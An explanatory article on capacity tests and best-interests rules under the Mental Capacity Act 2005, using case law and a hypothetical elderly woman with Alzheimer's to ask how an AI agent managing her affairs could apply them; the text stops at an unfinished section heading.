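# Capacity tests and the Mental Capacity Act's best-interests checklist as rules for AI agents

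## What does the Mental Capacity Act require before anyone decides for another adult?

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs what happens in England and Wales when a person aged 16 or over cannot make a decision for themselves. It covers decisions ranging from what to wear to whether to have major surgery. *Capacity* is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it has to be made. If a person lacks it, whoever acts or decides for them is the *decision-maker* and must act in the person's *best interests*. The Act gives steps for working out what those interests are but does not define the term.

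Mrs Pryce, a hypothetical woman of 76, lives alone and has early Alzheimer's disease. Two years ago, before her diagnosis, she set up an AI agent, an AI system that acts for its user as well as answering questions. It pays her bills, books her taxis and replies to routine messages. She has begun to lose track of what it does. She rings the taxi firm to book a journey that the agent has already booked. She asks her daughter who cancelled the window cleaner, although she told the agent to do it. When the agent asks her to approve a payment, she usually says yes, but her daughter is not sure that she reads the question.

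At the end of 2026, an agent of this kind can read a mailbox, operate websites, fill in forms, spend from a linked account and complete a job of many steps without asking at each one. It can therefore keep running Mrs Pryce's affairs smoothly after she has stopped following them, which is convenient but also a problem. Parliament wrote the Act for human helpers, and it contains nothing about AI agents. In the version current to June 2026, none of the headings of sections 1 to 69 refers to software.

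### From the common law to the Act

Until the Act came into force in 2007, English law had no general way for one adult to decide about another's care. The House of Lords faced this problem in 1989 in *Re F*, a case about whether doctors could sterilise a 36-year-old woman with a serious mental disability. The Crown's old protective power over such adults had lapsed, so no relative, doctor or judge could consent for her. The Law Lords relied on the principle of necessity and held that doctors could lawfully treat an adult who was unable to consent if the treatment was necessary and in her best interests. An older Court of Protection and powers of attorney that survived the loss of capacity covered money, but not health or where to live.

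The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales and recommends reforms, worked on the problem for several years before publishing a report, *Mental Incapacity*, with a draft bill in 1995. Parliament passed the Act ten years later, after a joint committee of both Houses had pressed the government to include a statement of principles in the Act itself. Those principles became section 1. The official guide to the Act, the Department for Constitutional Affairs' *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Code of Practice* (2007), acknowledges that much of the rest restates what judges had already established.

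The Commission's most lasting choice concerned what should count as lacking capacity in the first place. It had three candidates.

A *status* approach judges capacity by category, such as having a particular diagnosis or being detained in a psychiatric hospital. It is easy to apply, and everyone can tell how it applies to them. But it would have taken every decision away from Mrs Pryce on the day a doctor recorded her Alzheimer's diagnosis, when she could still do nearly everything she had done the day before.

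Under an *outcome* approach, the assessor judges capacity by the content of the choice, so a decision they find foolish counts as evidence of incapacity. The Commission objected that this penalises individuality. Some people also told the Commission they thought many doctors did this in practice, treating patients who agreed with them as competent and questioning the capacity of those who refused. Under such a rule, Mrs Pryce would lose control of her life once she disagreed with the person assessing her.

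The Commission recommended, and Parliament adopted, a *functional* approach, which asks whether the person can make this particular decision by understanding the relevant information, retaining it, using or weighing it, and communicating a choice. In an example from the Code, Mrs Arnold has dementia, and her son holds a power to manage her finances if she loses the capacity to do so. He goes shopping with her and sees that she finds what she wants and checks her change. She also used to manage her investments, but now she can't follow the options even after he explains them. He concludes that he may take over the investments, but that she should continue to manage her shopping money.

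The Act's test is mainly functional, but it keeps part of the status approach, because a person lacks capacity only if their inability to decide comes from an impairment of, or disturbance in, the functioning of the mind or brain. In 2014 the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejected all three approaches to capacity, including the functional one. It objected that states apply the functional approach to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that the approach presumes people can see accurately into another person's mind.

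Judging capacity for each decision, rather than once for each person, also creates a more practical problem, because the question is never permanently settled. Mrs Arnold's son can keep track of a few kinds of decision, but an agent that takes forty small actions a day for Mrs Pryce could have to consider her capacity forty times.

### The five principles

Section 1 lays down five principles, which govern everything that anyone does under the Act. Most of the examples here come from the Code.

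1. People start with capacity, and whoever thinks otherwise has to establish it. Mrs Pryce's diagnosis does not, by itself, transfer a single decision to her daughter.
2. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed. Hospital staff think that Mr Jackson, speechless and distressed after a road accident, cannot decide about his treatment, until a nurse tries sign language.
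3. An unwise decision does not, on its own, show a lack of capacity. Mr Garvey, who has a history of mental health problems, spends £2,000 of his savings on a camper van to tour Scotland. His nurse would rather he stayed near his care team, but he understands her worry and the choice is his.
4. Anything done under the Act for a person who lacks capacity must be in that person's best interests. David, a deafblind man with no formal communication, bangs his head against the wall all day because his teeth are decaying, and a dentist treats him on that basis.
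5. Before acting, the decision-maker must consider whether some less restrictive course would achieve the purpose as effectively. Sunil has a severe form of epilepsy and dislikes being watched closely, so his parents and carers settle on a protective helmet instead of constant observation.

Stated like this they sound uncontroversial. Most of the difficulty lies in how far each one reaches, and judges have trimmed several of them.

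The presumption of capacity is the principle people most often use as an excuse not to act. A worried professional can decline to look into a bad situation because the law presumes the person is able to choose it. *Mental Capacity Act / DoLS Codes of Practice Update* (Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and Allen, 2025), a barristers' guide to the outdated parts of the official guidance, counters this with the 2020 ruling in *Royal Bank of Scotland v AB* that, where there is legitimate doubt, the presumption "cannot be used to avoid taking responsibility for assessing and determining capacity". The same presumably applies to whoever designs an agent. Treating a user's click on "yes" as a valid decision relies on a presumption of capacity, and a run of confused instructions is a reason to stop relying on it.

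Unwise decisions need similar handling. In another of the Code's examples, Cyril, who has early dementia, buys almost £300 worth of fish from a man who calls at the house. He has always liked fish, and one extravagant purchase is not enough to show that he lacks capacity. But he had been careful with money all his life, and his daughter then finds that he has overpaid his cleaner several times and cannot account for some payments out of his savings. The Department for Constitutional Affairs treats choices that are out of character, or that repeatedly expose someone to serious risk, as grounds for investigating further, but not as proof that the person lacks capacity. An agent with access to Cyril's account would probably have noticed the pattern before his daughter did, but that would only have justified further investigation.

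The duty to help has a limit. In *Calderdale v LS* (2025), Mr Justice Cobb considered decisions that a person could make only within a continuous and in effect compulsory framework of protection, support and restriction. In his view, such decisions lack the self-determination that is part of having capacity.

The best-interests test applies only to decisions made under the Act, and many decisions about people with impaired capacity are made under other law. A council deciding what care to fund, for example, applies the tests in the Care Act 2014. In *N v ACCG* (2017), Lady Hale said that the court can therefore choose only among the options that the person could have chosen. If Mrs Pryce had no right to a live-in carer at public expense, nobody deciding for her can award her one.

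The Act requires decision-makers to consider the least restrictive option, but not to choose it. They may choose a more restrictive option if it is in the person's best interests. They should also ask whether anyone needs to make a decision at all, which an agent built to complete tasks may be poorly placed to do.

### Who decides when a person cannot

Whoever is looking after the person usually makes the decision. Section 5 protects a relative, care worker, nurse or doctor who does something in connection with a person's care or treatment, provided they first take reasonable steps to establish whether the person has capacity for the matter, and then reasonably believe that the person lacks it and that the act is in the person's best interests. The law then treats them as though the person had been able to consent and had done so. They remain liable for negligence and may not override a decision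 that an attorney or deputy has validly made. They may use restraint only where it is necessary to prevent harm to the person and proportionate to that harm.

Section 5 applies more widely than many professionals realise. Mrs Justice Theis confirmed in *Leicestershire County Council v P* (2024) that it is not confined to emergencies. Serious medical decisions do not automatically need a judge's approval either. Ruck Keene and colleagues cite a 2024 case, *Cardiff and Vale UHB v NN*, in which professionals seem to have wrongly believed that ending the pregnancy of a woman without capacity always required court approval. Section 5 can be enough when the clinicians and the family agree and nobody intends to impose treatment against the patient's wishes.

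A carer may arrange necessary goods and services and recover the cost, but the Act gives carers no general access to the person's bank accounts. Mrs Pryce's daughter could rely on section 5 to take her mother to a clinic, but she would need one of two kinds of formal authority to log in to her mother's account and pay the gas bill.

Mrs Pryce can give the better kind of authority herself by making a lasting power of attorney, a document that appoints someone, called an *attorney*, to decide for her. One type covers property and money, and another covers health and welfare. An attorney can use the health and welfare type only for decisions she can no longer make. She must have capacity to make the appointment, so her daughter has reason to raise it soon.

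If that is no longer possible, the *Court of Protection*, which rules on capacity and best interests in England and Wales, can make the decision itself or appoint a *deputy* to decide for the person. Under the Act, the court should prefer a single order where that is enough, and should keep any deputy's powers as narrow and brief as is practicable. Deputies for health and welfare are uncommon, largely because section 5 already lets carers and clinicians act without one. The *Public Guardian*, an official whose post the Act created, registers lasting powers of attorney, supervises deputies and investigates complaints about both. An AI agent's position depends on who may legally serve as attorney or deputy, which is a separate question.

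Nobody can use the Act to consent to marriage or sexual relations on another person's behalf, or to cast that person's vote.

### Refusing treatment in advance

An adult with capacity can make an *advance decision* to refuse a specified treatment in case they later lack the capacity to refuse it. If the decision is valid and applies to the situation that arises, it has the same force as a refusal made at the time by a patient with capacity. Doctors must follow it rather than decide for the patient on the basis of best interests, even if they think the refusal is a bad mistake. If the decision refuses life-sustaining treatment, the Act requires it to be in writing, signed and witnessed, and to state that it applies even if life is at risk.

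The power lets a person refuse treatment but not demand it, and it has no counterpart outside medicine. Mrs Pryce could bind her future doctors not to ventilate her, but she could not bind anyone to keep up her choir subscription or to keep the agent running. Somebody else would weigh her written wishes on such things as evidence when deciding what is in her best interests.

### The Code of Practice, and how far to trust it

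The Act is terse, and most people who use it learn it from the Code of Practice, which the government issued in April 2007 with Parliament's approval. Attorneys, deputies, professionals and paid carers, among others, have a legal duty to "have regard" to the Code. They may depart from it, but they must know what it says and be able to justify doing so. There is no specific penalty for a breach, but a court may take one into account as evidence. Unpaid family carers do not have this duty.

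The 2007 Code of Practice still stands. The government consulted on a replacement in 2022 and then dropped it. The official summary, *Draft MCA Code of Practice* (2022), states that it is not statutory guidance. In a press release, *Improved safeguarding and protections for vulnerable people* (2025), the government promised another consultation for the first half of 2026, mainly about new rules for depriving people of their liberty in care. The responses would inform a final Code. In June 2026, the British Institute of Human Rights' *The Supreme Court redefines how the right to liberty applies* still listed that consultation as "expected in 2026". The government's web page for the Code, *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice* (2013), shows no update after October 2020, when it added only an accessible format and details for ordering printed copies.

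On 2 June 2026 the Supreme Court changed the definition of a deprivation of liberty, and the government republished a Code of Practice the same day. This could mislead a casual reader, because the republished Code is the separate one on deprivation of liberty and its text dates from 2008. The Department of Health and Social Care's *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026) states that this Code does not fully reflect the new ruling.

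The main Code is now wrong in places after nineteen years of case law, and professionals should follow the courts where the two conflict. The most serious error is the order of the capacity test. Under the Code, an assessor looks first for an impairment of the mind or brain and only then asks whether the person can make the decision. The Supreme Court reversed that order in *A Local Authority v JB* (2021). In *MacPherson v Sunderland City Council* (2024), the Court of Appeal said that every assessment should follow the Supreme Court's order, whether or not a new Code is issued. A developer who based an agent's rules on the Code would therefore have it ask the questions in the wrong order.

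## How is capacity for a particular decision tested?

Section 2 of the Act combines the inability to decide and the impairment that causes it in a single test, and section 3 defines that inability.

Lord Stephens set out the sequence in *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), the Supreme Court ruling that corrected the order of steps in the Code. The assessor first defines the decision and identifies the information relevant to it. Next, the assessor applies the *functional test* of whether the person can understand, retain, and use or weigh that information, and communicate their decision. If the person fails this test, and only then, the assessor asks whether an impairment is the cause.

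Whoever asserts that a person lacks capacity must show that this is more likely than not (the balance of probabilities). They cannot establish it from the person's age or appearance alone, or merely from a condition or behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions about the person's capacity.

### Defining the decision

JB was a 38-year-old autistic man who badly wanted a sexual partner. Staff supervised him around women because he had touched some of them inappropriately. He understood how sex works, that it can lead to pregnancy or infection, and that he could refuse it. But he told a psychologist that a woman who had agreed to sex could not change her mind once it had begun.

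The trial judge asked whether JB could *consent to* sexual relations and decided that he could. The Court of Appeal thought this was the wrong question about a man who wanted to initiate sex, and asked instead whether he could decide to *engage in* it. Although JB's abilities had not changed, the new wording made the other person's consent part of what he had to understand, and the court found reason to believe that he lacked capacity. The Supreme Court agreed.

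How broadly to word the decision depends on the facts. In *PC v City of York*, the Court of Appeal refused to set fixed categories, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *PC & NC v City of York Council* (2013), a barristers' summary of the case. Lawyers for PC, a married woman with a learning disability, wanted the court to use standard "domains" such as care, contact and residence. Lord Justice McFarlane called these unwelcome and unnecessary. Some decisions, such as whether to marry, are assessed in general terms, regardless of who the other person is. But a court cannot sensibly assess whether a woman is able to decide to live with her husband without considering what he is like.

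JB's case involved no particular woman, so the judges framed the decision in general terms. Stephens cited an earlier judge's warning that assessing someone's capacity separately for every possible partner would be impracticable and a great intrusion into their private life. But he thought a narrower question could be right for a long-standing couple when one of them develops dementia.

### Listing the relevant information

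The *relevant information* is what a person must understand to make the decision, including the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding. Consequences for other people count too. For JB, the relevant consequences included the harm he might do to women and the prison sentence he might receive for it. The more serious the consequences, the more it matters that the person understands them.

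An assessor who does not think about consequences beforehand can miss the one that matters most. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) describes an example, *London Borough of Camden v BW*. An expert concluded that BW, a young autistic woman, had capacity to decide whether to take antipsychotic medication, but he had not asked her about losing her home. Her placement had said that she would have to leave after one more incident of aggression towards staff, and such incidents were more likely without the medication. She had previously been homeless and in prison. Senior Judge Hilder held that BW needed to understand and weigh the risk of losing her home, and that she could not. Mrs Justice Lieven upheld the ruling in 2026 and rejected the argument that losing the placement was too remote a consequence.

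The list must be limited, though. Stephens held that it would undermine autonomy to require people with impairments to foresee more consequences than people of full capacity do, or to analyse them in more detail. Hardly anyone who takes out a phone contract thinks about the clause on dispute resolution, so an assessor should not expect Mrs Pryce to. BW's case is consistent with this, since most people would think about their home if they knew that a decision could make them lose it.

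### Applying the four abilities

A person who lacks any one of the four abilities is unable to make the decision. Three of the abilities are fairly concrete, but the fourth, using or weighing the information, is much harder to assess. People can understand the information if they can follow an explanation suited to them, perhaps in simple words or pictures, and the duty to help them decide includes giving them that explanation. They need to retain the information only for long enough to decide, so Mrs Pryce may have capacity even if she forgets the conversation later that day. They can communicate their choice by any means.

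The King's College Hospital case shows how hard this can be to judge. C, a woman of about 50 whose kidneys had failed after an overdose, refused the dialysis that was keeping her alive. Without it she would probably die within five to ten days. One consultant put the chance of her kidneys recovering at 85 to 95%, although it was falling as the weeks passed. Two psychiatrists concluded that she could not use or weigh this prognosis, because she kept dismissing it.

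In *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and V*, Mr Justice MacDonald (2015) decided that the hospital had not proved that C lacked capacity. He found in her medical notes several occasions when she had acknowledged that she might recover. "I know that I could get better," she told one doctor, adding that she did not want it. Her doctors had also been less consistently optimistic than the psychiatrists supposed. On 2 November a doctor told her that nobody could predict how long recovery would take. The next day, a psychiatrist worried about her fixed belief that the time for recovery had passed.

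She had other reasons for refusing. She was exhausted and in pain, feared a lifetime on dialysis, and did not expect to regain the life she had enjoyed. In reasons published after C died, MacDonald held that considering a fact and giving it no weight does not show that a person is unable to weigh it. He found that one of the psychiatrists had expected too much by looking for a balanced and nuanced position. He also admitted that the case was finely balanced and that the evidence allowed several reasonable interpretations, which suggests that assessors may reasonably disagree.

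39 Essex Chambers' *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (2015), a largely admiring commentary, disputes one line of the judgment. The judge, MacDonald, read "unable to use or weigh" as requiring proof that a person can neither use nor weigh the relevant information. According to the commentary, it is enough that the person cannot do one of the two. The disagreement made no difference in C's case, but a developer turning the test into software would have to choose between the two readings.

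The choice could decide the case of a person who explains a risk well but cannot act on what they understand. The Code's example is someone with anorexia who understands what will happen if she does not eat, but whose compulsion not to eat is too strong for her to ignore. Stephens confirms that understanding alone may not be enough, because a mental disability can prevent someone from using what they understand.

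Suppose Mrs Pryce explains that anyone who phones and asks for her bank security code is a thief. The next morning a man phones and asks for it, and she reads it out. An interview would have shown only that she understood the risk. Her agent's log of calls and payments might show that this has happened four times, which is better evidence about her capacity than the interview. It still isn't conclusive, because fraudsters also deceive plenty of people with no impairment. An assessor would want to know whether she remembered the warning during the call, and a log is unlikely to reveal that.

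### What "appreciation" adds

Many American clinicians use a different list, which the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out in 1988 for patients consenting to treatment. The four abilities on the list are understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice. Appelbaum and Grisso later developed a structured interview based on these abilities. State laws differ in which of the four they require.

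The Act has direct equivalents for understanding and for expressing a choice, and reasoning roughly corresponds to using or weighing. The Act lists retention separately but does not mention appreciation, the ability to recognise that the information applies to oneself. Mrs Pryce would show understanding without appreciation if she accurately described how people with Alzheimer's lose track of their payments, then said how lucky she was not to have it.

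English law once had something similar. In *Re C*, a 1993 case about a psychiatric patient who refused to have his gangrenous foot amputated, the judge asked whether the patient believed the information and could understand and weigh it. Parliament did not make belief a separate requirement in the Act, so courts now consider it under the other abilities. In the King's College case, one of the psychiatrists worried that C, a different patient, did not believe her prognosis. MacDonald treated this as a question of whether her disbelief went so far that she could not use the information.

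Listing appreciation separately would make it harder to overlook. Mrs Pryce could pass an agent's short quiz on her understanding while thinking that it was about somebody else, even with every answer correct. But an assessor might treat a patient as incapable because she distrusts her doctors, and C had some reason to doubt hers. Appelbaum and Grisso tried to prevent this by counting a false belief against a patient only if it is substantially irrational, results from impaired thinking or emotion, and matters to the decision.

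### Asking what causes the inability

PC married in 2006, while her husband was serving a 13-year sentence for serious sexual offences. She believed his former wives had framed him. As his release approached, professionals thought living with him would put her in serious danger. The trial judge found that she was unable to understand and weigh that danger, and that this inability "significantly relates to" her learning disability.

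The Court of Appeal overturned his decision in 2013. The words in the Act are "because of", and McFarlane thought that looser phrases would weaken the link between the impairment and the inability to decide. The order of the test matters for the same reason, since an assessor who starts from a diagnosis and then finds a decision that looks dangerous can easily assume that the diagnosis explains the decision.

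PC had capacity for everything else, including marriage, except conducting the court case. The trial judge therefore needed to explain why her disability prevented her from deciding whether to live with her husband but not from making her other decisions. The evidence did not support any such explanation. Lord Justice Lewison added that if she had been able to promise to live with her husband, she must be able to decide to keep that promise, given that nothing relevant had changed since.

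MacDonald had a similar doubt about C. Even if she had been unable to use or weigh her prognosis, he would have found it difficult to attribute this to a personality disorder, because she might simply have been stubborn.

Mrs Pryce's Alzheimer's doesn't settle the question of cause either. She may be approving her agent's requests without reading them, but many people without dementia do the same. If she can read and understand a request when asked, her habit of clicking "yes" doesn't show a lack of capacity, though it is a reason to design the requests better.

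### Three decisions on one afternoon

Suppose Mrs Pryce has three decisions to make this afternoon. She wants to buy a winter coat for £120 and to give her daughter £5,000 towards a new kitchen. A solicitor has also brought her a lasting power of attorney to sign, which would let her daughter manage her property and money. The solicitor sees her alone because her daughter would receive the gift and hold the power of attorney.

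| Decision | Relevant information |
|---|---|
| Buying the coat | It costs £120; whether she needs it and can afford it; that the shop will take it back |
| Giving her daughter £5,000 | It is a gift, so she cannot demand it back; how much she has and would have left; what she may need the money for; that her son would get nothing |
| Granting the lasting power of attorney | Who the attorney is; that the attorney could deal with her money and home, including after she loses capacity; that the attorney must act in her best interests and within any limits she sets; that she can cancel it while she has capacity to do so; that without it the court may have to appoint someone |

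She can easily make the decision to buy the coat. The lining of her old one has gone, she knows what the new one costs, and she has kept the receipt from her last purchase at the same shop in case she needs to return something. Even if she had lacked capacity, the shop would have had some protection, because section 7 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires a person who lacks capacity to make the contract to pay a reasonable price for necessary goods, meaning goods that suit their condition in life and their actual requirements.

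She has more trouble with the decision about the gift. She has £11,000 in savings but thinks she has £60,000, which is what she had before paying for a new roof. The solicitor shows her a bank statement. She reads out the balance and is surprised, but two minutes later she says that £5,000 is not much out of £60,000. He writes the balance on a card and puts it in front of her, and the same thing happens. She cannot remember the balance long enough to use it, probably because of her Alzheimer's.

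This matters because the gift would take nearly half of what she has. The judge in *Re Beaney* (1978) held that the larger a gift is relative to the giver's assets, the more the giver has to understand. Mrs Pryce could still give her daughter £50 for her birthday. If she had £600,000 in the bank, the same mistake about the balance might not matter much.

She does better with the power of attorney, although it could affect far more of her money than the gift. She explains that her daughter would deal with the bank when she no longer can, would have to do what was best for her, and could be sacked in the meantime. She has chosen her daughter over her son because he is hopeless with money. She still does not know her balance, but this decision depends mainly on whom she trusts and with what powers. The solicitor concludes that she has capacity to sign it.

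In 1988 an English judge held, in *Re K, Re F*, that people could validly grant an earlier type of power of attorney even though they could no longer manage the affairs it covered. That ruling counts against an objection another assessor might raise, that she cannot understand what she is handing over if she does not know how much it is.

An agent that gave Mrs Pryce a single capacity score and treated the gift as the easier decision would get at least one of these decisions wrong. If the score was high enough for her to sign the power of attorney, the agent would also allow the gift, and if it was low enough to stop the gift, the agent would also refuse to let her choose her own attorney.

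### When to carry out an assessment

The law presumes capacity, so people need to go through these steps with Mrs Pryce only when there is reason to doubt her capacity, not every time she buys a coat. The Court of Appeal considered this issue in *TDB v Haringey* (2026), which Local Government Lawyer reported on before the hearing. The case concerned a young man with ADHD, autism and a personality disorder. The council had assessed his care needs without assessing his capacity. A High Court judge accepted this because of the presumption, and because he saw no cause for concern about the man's capacity.

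The Court of Appeal disagreed. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, presumptions and doubts* (2026), a legal commentary, quotes the main parts of the judgment. Lord Justice Baker held that if there is reason to doubt a person's capacity while a council is assessing their care needs, a suitably qualified professional must assess their capacity before the council finishes. He relied largely on the Care Act 2014. Under the Act, for example, a council must respect a person's refusal of a needs assessment only if the person has capacity to refuse, so the council has to know whether they do. Baker accepted that his ruling might mean more work and some extra cost for councils.

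According to the commentary, Baker's remarks are equally relevant to other professionals whose work may depend on a person's capacity. An AI agent has no duties under the Care Act, so for its designer his ruling mainly reinforces *Royal Bank of Scotland v AB*.

The Association of Lifetime Lawyers, whose members advise older and vulnerable clients, published its *Professional Guidance on Financial Capacity* on 22 June 2026. 39 Essex Chambers describes it as a guide to carrying out structured and defensible assessments of a person's capacity to manage their property and financial affairs. On 23 June, barristers at the same chambers issued a note for care providers on when a decision needs a formal, written capacity assessment and when it is enough to consider capacity informally as part of good care.

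Informal capacity tests would have to cover most of what an agent does in a day. A test is supposed to concern one decision, but "property and financial affairs" is a very broad heading. It includes all three of Mrs Pryce's decisions, yet she could buy the coat and choose her attorney but could not make the gift.

### Where one decision ends and the next begins

Suppose Mrs Pryce asks her agent to find a cheaper energy deal. The agent compares tariffs, fills in an application, supplies her bank details, cancels the old contract, pays a £75 exit fee and sets up a direct debit. This could count as one decision or six, and how we count affects whether she has capacity.

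If the agent treats each action as a separate decision, she may understand each one without realising that she has committed herself to a two-year contract. She could also give away £5,000 in a hundred gifts of £50, even though she lacks capacity to give it all at once. But if the agent treats everything as a single decision about managing her affairs, she could lose the right to buy a coat because she has difficulty with large gifts.

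In BW's case, the relevant information included the risk that refusing medication could lead to aggression and then to losing her home. By the same reasoning, if the agent's first action commits Mrs Pryce to the rest, she needs to understand the whole arrangement before the agent starts. The objection to testing a person separately for every possible sexual partner also applies to an agent that questions Mrs Pryce forty times a day.

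The agent could sensibly treat all the actions that serve one purpose as a single decision, and treat an action as a new decision when the relevant information changes. That might happen when she pays someone new, makes a payment she cannot recover or takes on a longer commitment. The agent would also need to keep running totals, or it would miss the hundred small gifts.

Setting up the agent was also a decision, and Mrs Pryce had the capacity to make it two years ago. Lewison's argument about keeping a promise may not cover everything the agent has done since, because he relied on the fact that PC's capacity had not deteriorated and her circumstances had not changed. Mrs Pryce has since developed Alzheimer's, and the agent may be doing things she never had in mind when she set it up.

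In court, a judge defines the decision after hearing from both sides, and an appeal court can redefine it, as happened in JB's case. A developer has to define decisions in advance for thousands of users, probably with something as crude as a spending limit. If the agent asks for approval only above £100, it will question Mrs Pryce about the coat, which she can decide about, and let all hundred £50 gifts through.

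## What happens when capacity comes and goes?

Suppose that some months after the afternoon when Mrs Pryce made her three decisions, she is clear in the mornings and confused by evening. At ten in the morning she can go through a bank statement with her daughter, but at eight in the evening she asks the agent to book a taxi to the school where she used to teach. She has *fluctuating capacity*, meaning that she has capacity for a decision at some times but not at others.

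The test in section 2 is whether a person can make a decision "at the material time", which is when the decision has to be made. A doctor's finding on Tuesday morning therefore doesn't settle whether Mrs Pryce can make a decision on Tuesday night. The Act does not deal expressly with fluctuating capacity. The barrister David Lock, in *Fluctuating capacity, the “longitudinal approach” and practical dilemmas*, quotes a 2017 Law Commission report on this gap. The Code advises choosing the time of day when a person is most alert, but it does not explain how to assess capacity for recurring decisions.

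The Supreme Court did not settle how to treat fluctuating capacity in JB's case. Stephens said that a court ordinarily makes a general assessment of capacity looking forward from the date of the hearing, and that evidence of fluctuation would be "an appropriate qualification" to it. Trial judges have disagreed about what that qualification should be.

### Single acts and continuing tasks

39 Essex Chambers' *A, B & C v X, Y & Z* (2012) summarises Mr Justice Hedley's decision in a case about X, a wealthy man whose wife died in 2008 after 56 years of marriage. Doctors diagnosed him with dementia a month later. In 2010 he announced that he would like to marry his carer. Relations with his three children broke down, and they went to court.

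Hedley would not declare that X lacked capacity to make a will. X would sometimes lack it, and more often as time went on, but there would be many times when he had it. Hedley warned that any new will would be open to serious challenge without medical evidence from the time X made it. He took the same view of a new power of attorney. But he found that X could not manage his own affairs, even though a "snapshot" would sometimes show that he could, because managing one's affairs is continuous and its demands "may be unpredictable and may occasionally be urgent".

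The difference is largely that a will can be scheduled. X's solicitor can pick a good morning for it and bring a doctor. Boilers break and fraudsters ring at any hour, so a person who can handle money only until three in the afternoon needs someone else to handle it after that. Mrs Pryce's lasting power of attorney was a single act, like X's will. Her solicitor needed her to have capacity for one meeting, and his notes of it will matter if her son ever disputes the document.

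Judging a continuing task one decision at a time can go badly wrong, as it did for CDM, a woman of 64 with a personality disorder and unstable diabetes who had already lost part of a leg. In 2018 Mr Justice Cohen found that her capacity to manage the diabetes fluctuated. In a passage Lock quotes, he said she had capacity when making appropriate decisions but lacked it when making "manifestly inappropriate" ones. This comes close to the outcome approach that Parliament had rejected. The psychiatrist in the case had thought that the only way to test her capacity for a decision was to ask whether the decision was reasonable.

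That October, staff at her care home found her vomiting bile and barely responsive. An ambulance had come the day before but left without her, because the crew judged that she had capacity to refuse.

When the case returned to court, Mr Justice Newton (2019), in *Royal Borough of Greenwich v CDM*, treated all of CDM's diabetes care as one decision, which the two experts called a "macro-decision". Whether she should eat a carrot depends on what she has already eaten and what she will eat later, and her diet affects her blood tests, her insulin and whether she needs to go to hospital. The Official Solicitor, who represents people unable to conduct their own court cases, suggested dividing her care into diet, testing, ordinary treatment and life-saving treatment, but Newton refused. He accepted that CDM could sometimes make one of the smaller decisions, but because she could not make the large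 one, in his view the issue of fluctuating capacity "simply does not arise".

CDM's capacity for the smaller decisions still fluctuated, but Newton had defined the decision so broadly that this no longer mattered. His broad definition is persuasive for diabetes, where a sensible choice at breakfast may do no good unless the rest of the day's choices fit with it. It is less persuasive for Mrs Pryce's money, since buying a coat on Monday has little bearing on whether she should pay the gas bill on Thursday. Newton stressed that he was deciding about CDM, not about other people or other illnesses.

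### The longer view

Hedley dealt with the problem more directly in the case of PWK, a young man who might well have had capacity when he was relaxed but often lost it when he was anxious. Many things could make him anxious, and he repeatedly had to make decisions about his care, his money and the people he saw, some of them at short notice. Hedley looked at his condition over time and found that he lacked capacity for all of these decisions. Lawyers call this way of assessing capacity the *longitudinal* approach, or the longer view.

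Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Fluctuating capacity* sets out his reasons. He doubted whether the Act let a court declare that someone's capacity fluctuates, and whether carers could apply such a declaration. He preferred the longer view because it was clearer and "establishes that the starting point is incapacity". The best-interests checklist would then protect PWK. The closer PWK was to having capacity when a decision arose, the more weight his views had to carry, and any decision made for him had to remain open to change.

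### Orders made in advance

Also in 2019, Mr Justice Cobb took the opposite approach with DN, a 25-year-old man with severe autism. DN could think clearly except during what everyone in the case called "meltdowns". 39 Essex Chambers' *Wakefield MDC and Wakefield CCG v DN and MN* (2019) explains that the court could authorise in advance the care he would receive during those episodes. Under the order, DN had capacity to decide about his home and care except during a meltdown. If staff reasonably believed that he was having one, they could follow a care plan attached to the order.

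Lawyers call this an *anticipatory declaration*. Mr Justice Hayden made a more troubling one in *Guy's and St Thomas' v R*. R was almost 40 weeks pregnant and detained in a psychiatric ward, but she had capacity to decide about the birth. She had told staff that a caesarean was "the last thing she would want". Her doctors thought there was a substantial risk that she would lose capacity in labour, and Hayden declared that if she did, they could lawfully follow their delivery plan, including a caesarean. He relied on section 15 of the Act, which lets the court rule on the lawfulness of acts "yet to be done", and said that judges should use the power sparingly. Nine days later R gave birth without a caesarean.

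Fovargue (2020), in *Anticipating issues with capacitous pregnant women*, objects that a judge cannot assess capacity at the material time before that time comes. Hayden could not know when or why R might lose capacity, or exactly what decision she would then face. Hayden had argued that the order protected R's freedom to change her mind during labour. Fovargue replies that it protected that freedom in only one direction, because a woman who had agreed to a caesarean could not withdraw her consent after losing capacity.

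Carers can use an order of this kind only if they can tell when it applies. In 2024 Mrs Justice Theis approved one for KZ, whose carers could clearly see when he was becoming too distressed to decide. The same year she refused one for a woman who sometimes dissociated, because home care workers would have found it hard to judge when she had lost capacity.

Cobb met this limit himself in the case of a 31-year-old woman who chose to be called Stitch. In June 2023, with everyone's agreement, he had found that she could make most decisions about her life. Her support staff began to doubt this almost at once. When the case came back, Cobb (2025), in *Calderdale Metropolitan Borough Council v LS & Anor*, found that she sometimes seemed to reason well about where to live and what care she needed, and at other times plainly could not. He considered her capacity over time and declared, "albeit with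 reservations", that she lacked capacity for those decisions. An advance order would have burdened her staff too heavily. He added that he did not know whether DN's order had been easy to use.

### Leaving it to the people on the spot

Later in 2025 a judge used neither method in the case of AW, an 18-year-old who had repeatedly harmed herself and tried to end her life. For about a year, courts had authorised carers to keep her behind locked doors with two staff at all times. An expert first advised that an advance order could work if her carers had clear criteria for applying it. After he gave evidence in court, all the parties agreed that nobody could describe clearly enough when she would lose capacity.

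Ms Justice Henke (2025), in *Darlington Borough Council v AW & Ors*, found that AW had capacity and declined to make the order. In another crisis, her carers could judge her capacity at that moment and rely on section 5, within the limits on restraint in section 6. In its October 2025 report, 39 Essex Chambers calls these sections the "first line" tools for such cases. Section 5 requires a reasonable belief, which need not be perfect, but a carer must be able to explain it coherently. The barristers also hoped that carers would work with AW to write down what she would want in a crisis.

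Henke's approach follows the Act's wording most closely, and it left AW in charge of her life between crises. But it also leaves a care worker to make the difficult judgment of whether she has capacity during a crisis, with nothing from the court to rely on.

### Does the longer view take away good days?

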